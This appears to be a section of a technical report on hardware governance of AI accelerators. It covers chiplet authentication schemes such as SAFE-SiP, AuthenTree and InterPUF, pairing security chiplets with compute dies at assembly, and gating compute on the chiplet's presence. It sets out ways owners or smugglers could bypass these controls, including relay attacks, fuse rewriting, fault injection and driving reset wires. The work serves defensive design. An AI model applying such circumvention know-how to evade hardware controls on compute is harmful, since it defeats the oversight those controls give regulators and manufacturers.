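Academic researchers have proposed several ways to authenticate chiplets, most of them meant to address counterfeiting. The researchers imagine an integrator who buys chiplets from several companies, sends them to an outside factory for assembly, and wants to know whether the finished package contains the right parts. A binding design must also work against the package's eventual owner, who may want it to contain the wrong parts.

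*SAFE-SiP* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2025) places an identifying circuit in each chiplet. A garbling circuit replaces each bit of the chiplet's signature with random labels, so that the checker can compare signatures without seeing them. The chiplet then hashes the result, and the integrator's trusted chiplet compares the hash with the expected value. After the first successful check, the system stores the hashes in write-once memory and compares new hashes with them at every start-up.

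It is unclear how SAFE-SiP combines these stored hashes with its protection against replay. A new hash can match a stored one only if the chiplet's output repeats, but an attacker could record and replay a repeating output. Tashdid and colleagues rely on random numbers in the garbling to prevent replay, but do not explain how a hash of randomised output would match the stored value. The nonces in the shared-key protocol avoid this problem because both dies know which random numbers to include.

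*AuthenTree* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2025), a later scheme from the same researchers, drops the garbling and the single trusted checker. Several chiplets authenticate each other first and then jointly authenticate the rest. Each session includes a nonce. If a chiplet fails authentication, a different group checks it again, over different wires where possible, to find out whether the chiplet or the connection is at fault. Sharing the decision removes the single point of failure in a package with many chiplets, but the scheme offers less to a package whose only checker is its one security chiplet.

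Tashdid and colleagues also compare their designs with three earlier schemes that, by their account, use a dedicated security chiplet. SECT-HI encrypts test results from the assembled package and embeds watermarks, so that a company can reject counterfeits before deployment. GATE-SiP adds authentication to the test port and uses authenticated encryption during testing. PQC-HI is closer to the protocols above because its chiplets use post-quantum cryptography to authenticate each other and agree on keys. The table's figures for these three schemes come from the comparison in *AuthenTree*.

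| Scheme | Reported size | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| SECT-HI | 5.11 square millimetres | 280 milliseconds |
| GATE-SiP | No estimate | No estimate |
| PQC-HI | 76,999 lookup tables with key exchange and signatures; 1,842 with key exchange only | 1 to 10 milliseconds per round |
| SAFE-SiP | 1.15 to 7.92 per cent of the test designs' cell area | 96 to 192 clock cycles, or about 1 to 2 microseconds at 100 megahertz |
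| AuthenTree | 0.48 to 2.02 per cent of the test designs' area | 96 clock cycles, or under 0.1 microseconds at 1 gigahertz |

PQC-HI's figures count lookup tables, the basic logic blocks of a reprogrammable chip, so they do not convert directly into square millimetres. They do show that post-quantum signatures need much more logic than key exchange. The comparison covers schemes with different purposes, so it does not show that AuthenTree does SECT-HI's job in one seven-hundredth of the area. The people who made the comparison also designed the two schemes that come out best in it.

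The percentages also depend on the test designs, which are small. AuthenTree's circuit occupies about 0.007 square millimetres in each, and the largest design measures only 1.5 square millimetres. On a 596-square-millimetre compute die, the size of AMD's Fiji, the same circuit would take up about 0.001 per cent of the area. A complete binding circuit would be larger, because AuthenTree assumes that chiplets already have a circuit that produces a hard-to-copy identity, and binding would also need protected storage and a way to stop the compute die. Even so, the size of the authentication circuit is unlikely to be an obstacle.

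The times cover calculation more than communication. AuthenTree sends its results through the chiplets' test interfaces. Das Sharma's slides give a speed of 5 to 100 megabits per second for JTAG, a common test interface. Even at the top speed, sending a 256-bit result would take 2.6 microseconds, well over AuthenTree's figure of less than 1 microsecond. SAFE-SiP is inconsistent about its clock speed. It refers in one place to a 1 gigahertz clock, but says elsewhere that the design was meant for 100 megahertz. Its longest signal path takes 8.5 nanoseconds, which limits the clock to about 118 megahertz.

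Tashdid and colleagues estimated the area, power and timing of both designs through synthesis with a 14-nanometre cell library. Synthesis software converts a circuit description into a list of standard cells and estimates their properties. For AuthenTree they also used software for reprogrammable chips. They report no manufactured chiplets and no tests inside a real package, and they tested tampering only by changing input bits and measuring how much the output changed.

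None of the five schemes, as Tashdid and colleagues describe them, makes a compute die refuse to run without a particular security chiplet. SAFE-SiP comes closest because it disables any chiplet whose hash doesn't match. But the integrator's trusted chiplet makes the comparison, and the paper does not say what the other chiplets do if that chiplet is removed. AuthenTree rejects chiplets that fail its checks, but it checks them only once. A designer could adapt AuthenTree's mutual checks so that the compute die is one of the checkers, but would still have to make the die refuse to run without the security chiplet.

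### Relay and the distance to the partner

All of these protocols show that the sender of an answer has access to the right key, but not where the key is. In the 2008 paper *Bootstrapping Trust in a "Trusted" Platform*, Bryan Parno described what he called the "cuckoo attack", which exploits this gap. A user wants to check a computer that contains a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip on the motherboard. Malicious software on the computer forwards the user's challenges to a security chip in another machine, which the attacker controls. That chip is genuine and its signatures are valid, so the user trusts the infected computer.

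A relay in an accelerator works in the same way, with the compute die in the user's place. Encryption does not help, since the relay can pass on encrypted messages without reading them. A UCIe connection can also extend beyond one package. Das Sharma's slides describe "retimers" that carry a link over other media, such as optical fibre to another part of a rack. Retimers have ordinary uses, but they show that a die can exchange valid messages with a partner well outside its package.

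The compute die can limit how far away its partner can be by measuring how long an answer takes. Electrical signals in a package or circuit board travel about 15 centimetres per nanosecond, roughly half the speed of light. If the compute die allows *t* nanoseconds more than a neighbouring chiplet needs, the challenge and answer can travel an extra 15*t* centimetres round trip, so the partner can be up to 7.5*t* centimetres away.

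| Extra time allowed | Greatest distance to the partner |
|---|---|
| 10 nanoseconds | 75 centimetres |
| 1 microsecond | 75 metres |
| 1 millisecond | 75 kilometres |
| 10 milliseconds | 750 kilometres |

A limit of 10 nanoseconds would keep the security chiplet inside the same server or close to it. The legitimate signal uses little of that time, because even a round trip over a 100-millimetre sideband takes only 1.3 nanoseconds.

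The compute die cannot enforce such a limit by timing a signature, because an attacker who has the genuine chiplet in a laboratory might speed it up with a faster clock. If a signature normally takes 10 milliseconds, finishing 10 per cent sooner would save 1 millisecond, enough to put the chiplet 75 kilometres away. The compute die would also have to allow for any variation in signing time from one run to the next. Timing a hash works much better. Making AuthenTree's 96-nanosecond hash 10 per cent faster would allow a distance of only 72 centimetres.

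Stefan Brands and David Chaum proposed separating the timing from the slow cryptography in their 1993 paper *Distance-Bounding Protocols*. A simplified version for the two dies would work as follows.

1. The security chiplet chooses 32 random secret bits.
2. The compute die sends one random bit and starts a timer.
3. The chiplet combines this bit with its next secret bit, using a single logic operation, and returns the result at once. If the two bits are equal it returns 0, and otherwise it returns 1.
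4. The dies repeat steps 2 and 3 until they have used all 32 secret bits. The compute die rejects the chiplet if any answer takes too long.
5. The chiplet sends a signature or a MAC over all the bits that it received and returned. The compute die compares these with its own record. This step can take as long as necessary.

A relay device in the package has to answer each bit before a distant chiplet could. It can guess the answer or send the distant chiplet a guessed challenge in advance. Either way, each round has a one-in-two chance of creating a mismatch between the chiplet's record and the compute die's, which the final signature or MAC would reveal. The chance of passing all 32 rounds is about 1 in 4 billion.

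The ordinary UCIe sideband is not ideal for checking distance by timing a reply. Das Sharma's 2025 presentation describes priority packets, which interrupt other traffic and take at most 60 nanoseconds to send, including a wait of up to 10 nanoseconds for the next point where they can interrupt. Because the wait varies, the compute die might have to allow 10 extra nanoseconds for the reply, and that alone would permit a distance of 75 centimetres. A dedicated wire and a small response circuit would give a tighter limit. The designer should also allow for attackers who send signals through air, where they travel at about 30 centimetres per nanosecond, so the same extra time would permit twice the distance.

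Another approach, proposed by Aleksa Deric and Daniel Holcomb in *Know Time to Die* (2022), is to check a chiplet system by measuring the signal delays between its dies. A relay would change those delays. Tashdid and colleagues object that the measurements are sensitive to environmental conditions, which would be a serious drawback in an accelerator whose temperature changes with its workload.

Distance bounding does not stop an attacker who has extracted the chiplet's key, because an imitation chiplet in the package can use the key to answer on time. It also does not stop an attacker from mounting the genuine chiplet a few centimetres outside the package, where its wires and power supply are easier to reach. If the dies are paired, though, this second attacker has to keep each chiplet beside its own accelerator and cannot leave it in a permitted country while the accelerator runs elsewhere.

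## How is one security chiplet paired with particular compute dies at assembly?

At assembly, the factory puts a security chiplet and particular compute dies in one package. Pairing makes this combination permanent by writing a record of the chiplet into the compute dies. Each die can then reject any other security chiplet, even a genuine one. How well this works depends on what the record contains, whether an attacker can change it, and who controls the equipment that writes it.

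### From "a genuine part" to "my part"

To check that a chiplet is genuine, a compute die needs only the public key of the authority that certifies chiplets. This key is the same for every compute die, so the designer can include it in the start-up program that the factory prints with the rest of the circuit. A pairing record is different for each die and can't be printed this way, so someone has to write it into the die after choosing its partner.

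The security model described in Semiconductor Engineering requires each chiplet to prove that it is "genuine" and "expected". The platform accepts only approved vendors, models, versions and lifecycle states. Any genuine chiplet that meets these criteria would therefore pass.

Apple's *Magic Keyboard with Touch ID* describes a consumer product that makes both checks. The keyboard's fingerprint sensor works with the Secure Enclave, a security subsystem on Apple's main chips. During pairing, the keyboard and the Secure Enclave exchange public keys and use certificates from Apple's authority to show that both are genuine. In later sessions, they rely on the identities they stored during pairing. A keyboard can be securely paired with only one Mac at a time, while a Mac can keep pairings with up to five keyboards.

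Apple pairs the keyboards it ships with Macs, but users can also pair one themselves. This makes it easy to replace a keyboard, but it would defeat a governance chiplet, because the accelerator's owner is the person most likely to want to change the pairing. Pairing an accelerator therefore has to require permission from someone other than its owner.

Many accelerators have more than one compute die. In these accelerators, each compute die needs a record of the security chiplet, and the chiplet needs a record of each compute die. If the factory paired only one of two compute dies, an owner could try to run the other alone.

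### A shared secret in both dies

The simplest record is a secret key *K* that the factory puts in both dies and in no other package. Anyone who reads *K* from either die can imitate the other, so *K* is only as safe as the less protected die. The compute die may be the easier target, because its designers have other priorities while the security chiplet's designers can concentrate on protecting keys.

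Designers should assume that an attacker may be able to read a fuse. In Raspberry Pi's public hacking challenge for its RP2350 microcontroller, several teams recovered a secret from the chip's antifuse memory. Researchers have also used software alone to extract a root secret from a generation of server processors, because the fuse controller did not restrict writes.

Writing to the memory can be as useful to an attacker as reading it. Suppose *K* occupies 256 fuses, each of which can change from 0 to 1 but not back. An attacker who can write to them could set every remaining 0 to 1, making the key 256 ones, and then put the same key in an imitation without learning the original. Write access can also reveal the original key, because if setting a bit to 1 doesn't change the die's answers, that bit was already 1.

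A shared secret therefore needs protection against both reading and writing. A common defence against writing is a lock bit, an extra fuse that makes the circuit block any further changes to the record.

### A fused hash of the partner's public key

The compute die can instead store a 256-bit hash of the security chiplet's public key in its fuses. At start-up, the chiplet sends the full key, and the compute die hashes it and compares the result with the stored hash. If they match, the die uses the key to check the chiplet's signature. Storing a hash saves space, since a public key for post-quantum signatures can be more than a kilobyte long.

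Reading this record gains an attacker nothing, because both the public key and its hash can be public.

An attacker who can write to the fuses might try to replace the stored hash with the hash of their own key. The new hash must have a 1 wherever the old one does, because no fuse can return to 0. If the stored hash has *w* ones, a random new hash fits with probability 2^-*w*. For example, 0101 has two ones, so only 4 of the 16 four-bit values fit (0101, 0111, 1101 and 1111).

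A 256-bit hash has 128 ones on average. If it has exactly 128, a new key's hash fits with probability 2^-128. The attacker can generate as many keys as they like, but would need about 2^128 attempts to find one that fits.

| Ones in the stored record | Chance that the hash of a random new key fits |
|---|---|
| 128, the average for a complete hash | 1 in 3 × 10^38 |
| 98, about the lowest to expect among 10,000 dies | 1 in 3 × 10^29 |
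| 20, after an interrupted write | 1 in a million |
| 0, before pairing | Certain |

A die with unwritten fuses, as in the bottom row, accepts whatever key someone writes first. A thief who diverts compute dies before pairing could write the hash of their own key and supply imitation chiplets to match. The die would correctly enforce the thief's record, so the thief wouldn't need to break any cryptography. An interrupted write is nearly as bad, since a computer can quickly try a million keys to find one whose hash fits the fuses already written.

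The lock bit does not protect an unpaired die, because the factory sets it only after writing the pairing record. The die should therefore stay idle while its lock bit is unset, and it should accept a pairing record only with a valid signature from the manufacturer's pairing authority. If the die has spare slots for recording a replacement chiplet after a repair, each empty slot needs the same protections.

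For a complete hash, the lock bit mainly prevents damage. Without it, faulty or malicious software could set extra fuses and leave the die with a record that no chiplet can match. A designer can also make changes detectable by using nine more fuses to record how many zeros the hash contains. Setting another fuse in the hash lowers the actual number of zeros, and setting one in the count raises the recorded number, so an attacker cannot alter a complete record and keep the two numbers equal. The same kind of count would expose an attempt to turn a shared secret into all ones.

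These calculations assume that the attacker cannot restore a fuse to 0 and that the checking circuit reads the fuses correctly. Many chips copy fuse values into registers at start-up, and a glitch at that moment might produce a wrong copy without changing any fuse. The attacker has to repeat the glitch at every start-up, whereas a rewritten record would last.

### A key derived from physical variation

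A PUF can give each die its own key without anyone having to program it. Synopsys, which sells SRAM-based PUFs, offers three levels of assurance for chiplets. The lowest uses 0.2 kilobytes of SRAM as an approximate fingerprint to identify a chiplet. The next uses symmetric keys unique to each chiplet, and the highest combines PUFs with certificates. These are Synopsys's claims about its own products, and they cover identifying and protecting chiplets, not stopping a compute die from working without its paired security chiplet.

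A compute die with a PUF still needs a record of which security chiplet to accept, but it can use its PUF key to protect that record. For example, it could encrypt the record, add a message authentication code, and store both in ordinary flash memory. An attacker who read the flash would see only ciphertext. If they changed the record or copied one from another accelerator, the code would fail verification.

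Unlike fuses, though, flash memory can be erased. An attacker could delete the record so that the compute die appeared never to have been paired, or restore an old record after an authorised change. The die therefore needs at least one fuse to show that pairing has happened, and a way to tell the latest record from earlier ones.

Most PUFs also need helper data, which is stored information that lets the die correct cells whose values change between readings. In a well-designed PUF, the helper data reveals little about the key. Although the helper data is not secret, it needs protection from tampering, because an attacker who can modify it can usually stop the die from working and, if the PUF is poorly designed, might learn something about the key by observing which changes cause errors.

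### Pairing during assembly

A thief could divert compute dies before they are paired, so binding depends on the security of the factory's procedure. The following steps are an illustrative design based on the protections above, not a description of an existing production line.

1. While the dies are still on their wafers, the factory tests them. Each die generates a private key internally and sends out the matching public key, for which the manufacturer issues a certificate. The compute dies stay locked, and each holds a serial number and the public key of the pairing authority.
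2. The assembly company mounts the compute dies and the security chiplet in the package and tests the connections.
3. The tester, a machine that sends signals to the package and checks the responses, reads the certificates of both dies. It passes them to a hardware security module, a hardened device that uses secret keys without revealing them.
4. The key module verifies the certificates and checks that neither die already has a partner. It then signs an authorisation that names these particular dies.
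5. The compute die checks the signature, writes the hash of the chiplet's public key into its fuses, reads it back and sets the lock bit. The chiplet records the compute die's key.
6. The tester restarts the package to confirm that the dies accept each other, and the key module signs a log entry.

The authorisation includes the compute die's serial number, so it doesn't work for any other die. To use locked dies stolen from a warehouse, a thief would have to defeat the signature check or get the authority's help. The key module also counts authorised pairings. If a factory received 10,000 compute dies and authorised 9,400 pairings, the manufacturer could ask to see the other 600 dies. An insider might steal good dies by reporting them as failures, so a credible inventory has to include scrapped dies.

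An insider who can misuse the key module poses a greater threat. If the module still checks certificates, the insider could pair stolen compute dies with stolen genuine chiplets, producing accelerators that have working security chiplets but are missing from the sales records. If the insider can also obtain a false certificate, they could pair the dies with imitation chiplets. To limit this risk, the manufacturer could deny the assembly company the power to issue certificates and require two organisations to approve each batch of pairings.

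The factory could choose partners before mounting the dies or pair them after assembly. Choosing partners earlier would shorten the time unpaired dies spend in storage, but the factory would have to keep each die with its partner throughout assembly, and a fault in one would leave the other without a usable partner. Pairing after assembly avoids the need to track partners, but the compute dies remain unpaired for longer. Running the full performance test before pairing avoids pairing good dies with bad ones, but it needs a test mode that an attacker could also use.

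Someone must also keep a record of which dies belong together. If the dies use public keys, the record needs only serial numbers and hashes. A thief could not use a copy of it to imitate a chiplet, but the manufacturer would still have to prevent unauthorised changes. If the record were instead a database of shared secrets, a single theft could compromise every accelerator in it.

With shared secrets, the factory can avoid creating such a database by having the two dies calculate *K* themselves using Diffie–Hellman key agreement. The tester then sees only public values, and the dies' certificates protect the exchange. Apple follows a similar principle for a key that stays on a single chip. According to Apple's *The Secure Enclave*, since the A9 processor the Secure Enclave has generated its own root key during manufacturing and written it to fuses. Because this happens entirely inside the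 Secure Enclave, neither Apple nor its suppliers can access or store the key.

### InterPUF

*InterPUF* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, January 2026) proposes tying chiplets to manufacturing variation in the interposer. It assumes a reconfigurable interposer, in which a grid of small switches can send signals between chiplets along different routes. A controller in the interposer manages the authentication.

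The controller obtains each bit by sending signals along two routes of equal length and recording which arrives first. Tiny differences in the wires and switches determine the result, so two interposers of the same design give different patterns of bits. For a grid of 16 by 16 switches, Tashdid and colleagues suggest 40 to 80 pairs of routes with eight variations each, or 320 to 640 candidate bits. They expect 60 to 80 per cent of these to stay stable as temperature and voltage change. That leaves between 192 and 512 bits, so the smallest arrangements would not supply the 256 they want. The interposer then hashes the stable bits into a 256-bit digest called *R\**.

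Enrolment, their term for recording the reference values, takes place at the outside company that assembles and tests the packages. The tester runs a signed program. A hardware security module confirms the tester's identity, controls the cryptographic operations and signs the logs. For each chiplet, the process produces a value *G*:

*G* = SHA256(ID, SIG, *R\**, ENROLLTAG)

SHA256 is a standard hash function, applied here to the four items joined together. ID is the chiplet's identifier, SIG is either the vendor's signature or a secret in the chiplet that supports the identifier, and ENROLLTAG is a label for the enrolment. The interposer stores *G* in protected memory as a commitment, a value that fixes its inputs without revealing them. If someone moves the chiplet to another interposer, *R\** will be different, and the same calculation will no longer produce *G*.

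The security module also signs a manifest for each device, containing its identity, production data and details of the digest and the tester. The designer keeps the manifest in a secure repository, while the assembly company keeps only pass or fail results and non-sensitive logs. The company that handles the packages therefore does not also control the reference records. But enrolment still depends on that company's premises. Tashdid and colleagues include packaging companies among the possible attackers, yet assume that enrolment uses a trusted environment or procedure. If someone altered a package before enrolment, the tester could record the altered state as the correct one.

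At start-up, the interposer and the chiplet jointly recalculate *G* using two-party computation, which lets each side use secret inputs without revealing them to the other. The interposer receives only the match result and a session token. A fresh nonce prevents replay.

The paper's abstract gives an authentication time of tens of nanoseconds, but this leaves out the slowest step, the joint calculation, which takes 5 to 30 microseconds because it sends 0.6 to 1 megabyte of data. A race between two routes takes about 2 nanoseconds, and a hash takes less than 32. Even 30 microseconds is insignificant at start-up, but the estimate assumes a link that carries 32 to 128 gigabytes per second. Over the 800-megabit-per-second UCIe sideband, the same data would take 6 to 10 milliseconds, so a designer would have to accept that delay or start the main link before authentication finished.

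InterPUF ties each chiplet to the interposer rather than to another die. Enrolling a compute die and a security chiplet on the same interposer would connect them indirectly, but the interposer does the checking, so nothing would check the compute die if an owner moved it to an ordinary interposer. Tashdid and colleagues argue that the authentication circuits are hard to remove because they are interwoven with the routing. That may hinder someone who edits the interposer's design, but not an owner who replaces the whole interposer. For binding, the compute die would have to store a value that depends on *R\** and stay idle unless the interposer could prove that it had the right value.

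All the evidence comes from simulation and circuit synthesis. In five simulated chips, about 46 per cent of the response bits differed between chips, close to the ideal of 50. Repeated readings of the same chip agreed on about 98 per cent of bits, but a hash changes completely if even one input bit is wrong. At the simulated error rate of 1.9 per cent per bit, and assuming independent errors, a 256-bit reading would be entirely correct less than 1 per cent of the time. Stricter selection of bits or error correction could solve this, though the paper describes stored correction data as optional. It is also unclear from the paper whether the interposer measures *R\** again at each start-up or reads a saved copy. If it reads a saved copy, security would depend largely on protecting the memory that holds it.

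Tashdid and colleagues also tried to predict the PUF's responses with machine learning. They trained a logistic regression model on 8,000 responses, and its accuracy on 3,000 new ones was about 47 per cent, no better than guessing. Logistic regression is a simple method, so a stronger one might still succeed. The routing and PUF circuits occupy less than 0.001 square millimetres in their 14-nanometre synthesis, but the researchers have not built a prototype in silicon or on a reprogrammable chip. They also acknowledge that reconfigurable interposers are still being researched, while most packages use fixed wiring.

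### Pairing in products on sale

Manufacturers have paired components in phones, computers and servers for years, so factories can already write individual secrets and fuse keys in volume. These products are not evidence that any manufacturer has made an AI accelerator's compute die depend on one particular chiplet.

Apple (2026) states that each built-in fingerprint sensor and its corresponding Secure Enclave receive a strong, random shared key at the factory, and that this key differs for every sensor. Both sides contribute random values to a session key, which encrypts and authenticates the fingerprint data. The main processor forwards the data but cannot read it. A replacement sensor without the right key could not complete this exchange, but the user could still unlock the device with a passcode.

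Apple's secure storage is a closer parallel because a device that loses it can't unlock its passcode-protected data. Since the A12 and S4 processors, Apple has paired the Secure Enclave with a separate Secure Storage Component, which has its own unchangeable start-up code, random number generator, device key and physical tamper detection. The two communicate over an encrypted and authenticated protocol. The storage component holds random values needed to unlock the data, and a different component can't supply them.

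Earlier Apple devices used a simpler memory chip for this purpose. Only the Secure Enclave was connected to it, but the chip had no dedicated security features, and Apple says it did not guarantee exclusive access beyond its physical attachment. A security chiplet that relied only on its wiring would have the same weakness, because an attacker who reached the wires could connect something else to them.

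The Replay Protected Memory Block (RPMB), a small region in many flash storage chips, is a more widespread use of a shared secret. The host processor and the storage chip authenticate messages with a shared 256-bit key, and a counter prevents an attacker from repeating an old write command. The SD Association's *Replay Protected Memory Block (RPMB)* says that, because of the shared secret, manufacturers will probably use RPMB mainly in products that combine specific cards with specific hosts.

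The host can write the RPMB key only once. Until it does, the storage chip answers read requests with a missing-key error, according to NXP's developer guide *i.MX RT eMMC RPMB Enablement* (2023). A blank chip therefore refuses authenticated operations, but whoever writes the key first controls the region. A compute die that stayed idle until pairing but accepted any first partner would have the same weakness.

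NXP lets developers either supply the RPMB key themselves or have the processor generate a random one and store it encrypted. Supplying the key leaves room for mistakes. The manual for Digi's boards mentions a default test-key file in which all 256 bits are zero. If a manufacturer used that file in production, every device would have the same publicly known key, and an update couldn't fix the mistake because the key is permanent.

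RPMB also shows why both chips that share a secret need to protect it. Modern phones usually generate and use the key inside a protected part of the processor, but Fukami, Buurke and Geradts (2024) extracted the key from the storage chip.

AMD's Platform Secure Boot uses fuses to tie a server processor to a firmware-signing key. AMD told the technology site ServeTheHome, in a statement quoted in the forum thread *Hardware Vendor Lock (AMD PSB etc.)*, that its processors leave the factory unlocked and work with any manufacturer's motherboard. Using a processor for the first time in a board with the feature enabled sets the processor's fuses. After that, it works only in boards whose firmware is signed with the same key.

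Server makers have adopted the feature unevenly. ServeTheHome (2020) reported that Dell used it, while HPE said it did not permanently store its key in AMD processors. Dell described the feature as a defence against attackers who plant persistent malicious firmware. ServeTheHome's *Lenovo is Using AMD PSB to Vendor Lock AMD CPUs* later reported the same kind of lock in Lenovo's servers and workstations.

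| Product | What the record identifies | What the partner's absence prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Apple fingerprint sensor | One individual sensor | Unlocking with a fingerprint |
| Apple Secure Storage Component | One individual component | Access to passcode-protected data |
| Replay-protected flash memory | Any host that has the key | Changes to the protected region |
| AMD processor with Platform Secure Boot | Any board with firmware signed by the same key | Use of the processor |

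AMD's feature comes closest to binding because it is the only one in the table that stops a processor from working. But its fuses identify a server maker's signing key, so an owner can still move the processor between boards whose firmware is signed with that key. To identify one security chiplet, the fuses would have to hold the hash of a key that belongs to that chiplet alone. This need not take more fuses, but the factory would have to write a different value into each processor. It would also have to write that value before the processor left its control, because AMD's processors leave the factory in a state where they accept any key.

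## How can a compute die be made unable to work without its partner?

Authentication and pairing let a compute die check whether its own security chiplet is present, but the check protects nothing unless its result affects whether the die can compute. A designer can use a gate or a dependency to give it that effect. The designs below are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest, and the stronger ones need more new circuitry on the compute die.

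### Gates and dependencies

A gated compute die already has all the circuits it needs to multiply matrices, and the gate only keeps some of them from running until a check succeeds. The result of the check is a single bit, and the attacker knows which value they want, so they can ignore the cryptography and attack the comparison, the register that stores the result, or the wire that carries it.

If the compute die can't work without something the chiplet provides, forcing a check to return "yes" achieves nothing, because the die still lacks it. The attacker has to obtain it or build a substitute.

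How hard it is to run a compute die without its security chiplet depends on what data the chiplet supplies. If every die of a model needs the same data, an attacker who steals one copy can use it on all of them. If each die needs different data that never changes, the attacker can record it once per die and then discard the chiplet. The attack is hardest when the data differs between dies and also changes continually. A fixed "enable" code that the die merely compares with a stored value is a gate rather than a dependency, because the die does not use the code in its computation.

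### A reset line held by the chiplet

The simplest method is a wire from the security chiplet to the compute die's reset input. The security chiplet uses it to hold the compute die in reset, the waiting state after power-on, until the chiplet's conditions are met. This takes almost no area, and it would work with a compute die not designed for binding, since chips generally have a reset input.

It is also the easiest gate to bypass. The wire carries a constant voltage while the die runs, and an attacker can supply that voltage from another source. The attacker has no secret to extract, and the wire is in the same place in every package, so a method that works on one accelerator works on all of them. The only work left for each device is reaching the wire inside the package.

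A chiplet that controls the compute die's power supply is somewhat harder to replace, because the attacker has to reproduce the right voltages in the right order. But the attacker can measure both on a working accelerator.

### A check in the start-up code

A stronger design moves the gate into the compute die. The die's unalterable start-up program authenticates the chiplet and enables the arithmetic units only if authentication succeeds. O'Gara and colleagues cite secure boot as an existing example of an extreme restriction, since a chip does not start if its firmware fails the signature check.

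An attacker can no longer get past the check by driving one external wire. They might find a bug in the start-up program, which would be a class break. Otherwise they can try fault injection: disturbing a circuit with a voltage glitch, an electromagnetic pulse or a laser so that it skips a step or calculates it wrongly.

Published attacks show that fault injection can defeat start-up checks even on chips designed to resist it. The RP2350, the microcontroller in Raspberry Pi's hacking challenge, combines secure boot with dedicated protection against faults. Stacksmashing's *Of Boot Vectors and Double Glitches* reports that the challenge ran from August 2024 to January 2025 and produced five attacks. Muench, Cullen and colleagues report in *Security through Transparency* that fault injection remained possible despite the protections. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) says that the chip's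 glitch detectors missed a significant share of voltage glitches even at their most sensitive setting. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* lists effective mitigations for at least one of the attacks. An accelerator is much larger and more complicated than a microcontroller, so these results do not show how hard one would be to attack, but they do show that adding detectors is not enough to make a gate safe.

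A fault injection attack can be useful even if it rarely succeeds. The survey *Physical and Software Based Fault Injection Attacks Against TEEs in Mobile Devices* (2024) describes an attack on Android's secure boot that worked in 83 of 15,000 tries (0.55 per cent), or once every 15 minutes. A 15-minute delay is trivial for a training run that lasts weeks.

The effect of a successful fault may last only until the next restart, though, and a large run needs thousands of accelerators. Unless the attacker can make that effect permanent, they need fault equipment for every package or a way to move the equipment between packages while the packages keep running.

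### Repeating the check

Petrie and Aarne mention the common defence of repeating important steps several times, in series or in parallel, and looking for inconsistencies. *SAT-based Formal Fault-Resistance Verification of Cryptographic Circuits* (2023) adds a third form of redundancy, error-detecting codes, which reveal a changed bit without repeating the whole calculation.

Suppose a die makes three independent checks, and an attack gets past each one 1 per cent of the time. The attack then gets past all three with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or once in a million tries. At one try every five seconds, an attacker would wait an average of about 8 minutes to get past a single check and 58 days to get past all three.

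Multiplying the checks' failure probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. Three checks can all fail from one disturbance if they share a power supply, and they will all return the same wrong answer if they read the same corrupted register. If such a common failure happens once in 1,000 tries, the attacker succeeds about once in 1,000 tries, and adding a fourth check barely helps.

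Attackers also choose their faults, whereas engineers developed much of this redundancy for places such as space and nuclear reactors, where faults are accidental. *Electromagnetic fault injection against a System-on-Chip, toward new micro-architectural fault models* (2019) warns that a security designer must treat the faulty value as intentional. *InjectV* (2026) simulated attacks on PIN-checking programs with several layers of protection, including double tests, backup copies and step counters. Faults aimed at the decisions that directly controlled authentication often bypassed the other layers. Random faults would have needed an estimated 1.1 million injections, 24 times as many as the guided faults, to match their success rate.

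The figure of one in a million also holds only if every failure sends the attacker back to the beginning. If they can retry a failed check without repeating the ones they have passed, they need about 300 tries in total.

A limit on retries would help, but the die has to keep a record of failed checks while the power is off. It could blow a fuse after each failed check, although an attacker might cut the power first. Blowing the fuse before each check prevents this, but it also uses up a fuse at every legitimate start-up. A strict limit could also lock out an owner whose power supply is unreliable.

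Redundancy has another weakness when the check uses a secret key. In an ineffective fault attack, the attacker learns about the key from faults that leave the result correct, which comparing repeated results does not detect. A compute die that stores only its partner's public key has no secret key for this attack to reveal.

### A usage allowance that runs out

To guard against a chiplet that disappears after start-up, the compute die can hold an allowance that falls as the die works, and stop when the allowance reaches zero. The security chiplet sends authenticated top-ups, perhaps once a second.

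O'Gara and colleagues divide such a system into licences, meters and throttling actions. The meter could count elapsed time, energy, arithmetic operations or data transferred to memory. They cite Petrie's earlier argument that clock cycles are the best single measure, because a chip can count them fairly easily and with less risk of tampering, and the count roughly tracks the operations in a training run. As an example of a licensing system already on sale, they give Intel On Demand, which lets customers buy licences to unlock processor functions. It shows that licensed hardware is commercially practical, but it was not built to withstand a state or a well-funded smuggler.

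An allowance is still a gate, but the attacker's target is now the counter, which they could try to stop from falling or make jump to a large value. A smaller counter limits how much a jump can add. Suppose a die runs at 1.5 gigahertz and receives one second's allowance at a time. In a 64-bit counter, a fault that sets one of the highest bits could add 2^60 cycles, enough to run for 24 years. A 31-bit counter can hold only about 1.4 seconds' worth, so the attacker would have to repeat the fault continually. Petrie also suggests using several redundant counters, so that changing one is not enough.

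The designer must also decide what happens at zero. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) proposes slowing the accelerator by restricting its memory system, using fewer than about 10,000 added flip-flops (circuits that each store one bit). In simulations of an Nvidia A100 running language models, reducing the shared on-die cache to an eighth of its size cut performance by up to 80 per cent while the model processed a prompt, but had a negligible effect while it generated text. Increasing the cache's delay eightfold slowed text generation but had a negligible effect on prompt processing. A throttle therefore needs both restrictions to slow both phases. The simulations covered inference, not training.

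Slowing a die is weaker than stopping it, because 50,000 accelerators that each keep a fifth of their performance would match 10,000 unrestricted ones. Ma and Forzani are mainly concerned with keeping an AI system within its limits, and they assume that nobody can alter the chip. Their work shows what a gate might control, but not whether the accelerator's owner could bypass it.

### Firmware or calibration data

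The manufacturer can make the compute die depend on the security chiplet, rather than merely be gated by it, by withholding something the die needs to work. For example, it might encrypt the die's firmware so that only the chiplet can decrypt it. At start-up, the chiplet would decrypt the firmware and send it to the die over the authenticated link. Without the chiplet, the die's arithmetic units might be intact, but it would have no usable firmware to configure or schedule them.

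The weakness is that firmware can be copied, and every accelerator of a given model normally uses the same firmware, so one leaked copy would unlock them all. Petrie and Aarne describe the same class break for firmware withheld after tampering. Checking the firmware's signature does not help, because a leaked copy of genuine firmware still has a valid signature.

Petrie and Aarne's other example is tuned coefficients, the settings that adjust an accelerator's circuits. If each die needs its own values, those copied from one accelerator will not work in another. But the manufacturer must have a procedure for finding those values, and an attacker who steals it could use it on every die. An attacker could also record the values from each working accelerator before removing its chiplet.

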